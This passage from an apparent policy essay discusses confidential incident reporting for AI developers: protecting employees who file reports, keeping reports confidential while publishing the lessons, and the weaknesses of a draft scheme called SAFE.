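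Such a program would have to protect employees from dismissal and from lawsuits over confidential information. Removing names would not be enough to hide who filed a report, because perhaps five people at one company know about a particular test. The reader might have to wait for similar reports from several developers before publishing anything. Victims could still sue the company if its employees were protected, so the case for protecting employees is much stronger than the case for corporate immunity.

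### Whether the lessons should be public

Accascina's rule is that reports should stay confidential and lessons should be public. He would allow exceptions only if they were narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The company involved could correct errors and point out dangers, but it wouldn't make the final decision on publication.

SAFE's draft is weaker on this point. It makes the 30-day public account "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", and a company could probably cite a legal constraint for almost any incident. Some delay is reasonable, since describing an unrepaired flaw could help an attacker. But companies outside SAFE also develop AI, and a small one that never sees the lesson may repeat the mistake.

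Many lessons can be shared without naming a company. After the Claude intrusions, an agency could have told every developer to check that its test systems really had no route to the internet. But to warn other customers of the partner that built those tests, the agency would have had to name the partner, just as NASA had to name the runway with the dazzling lights.
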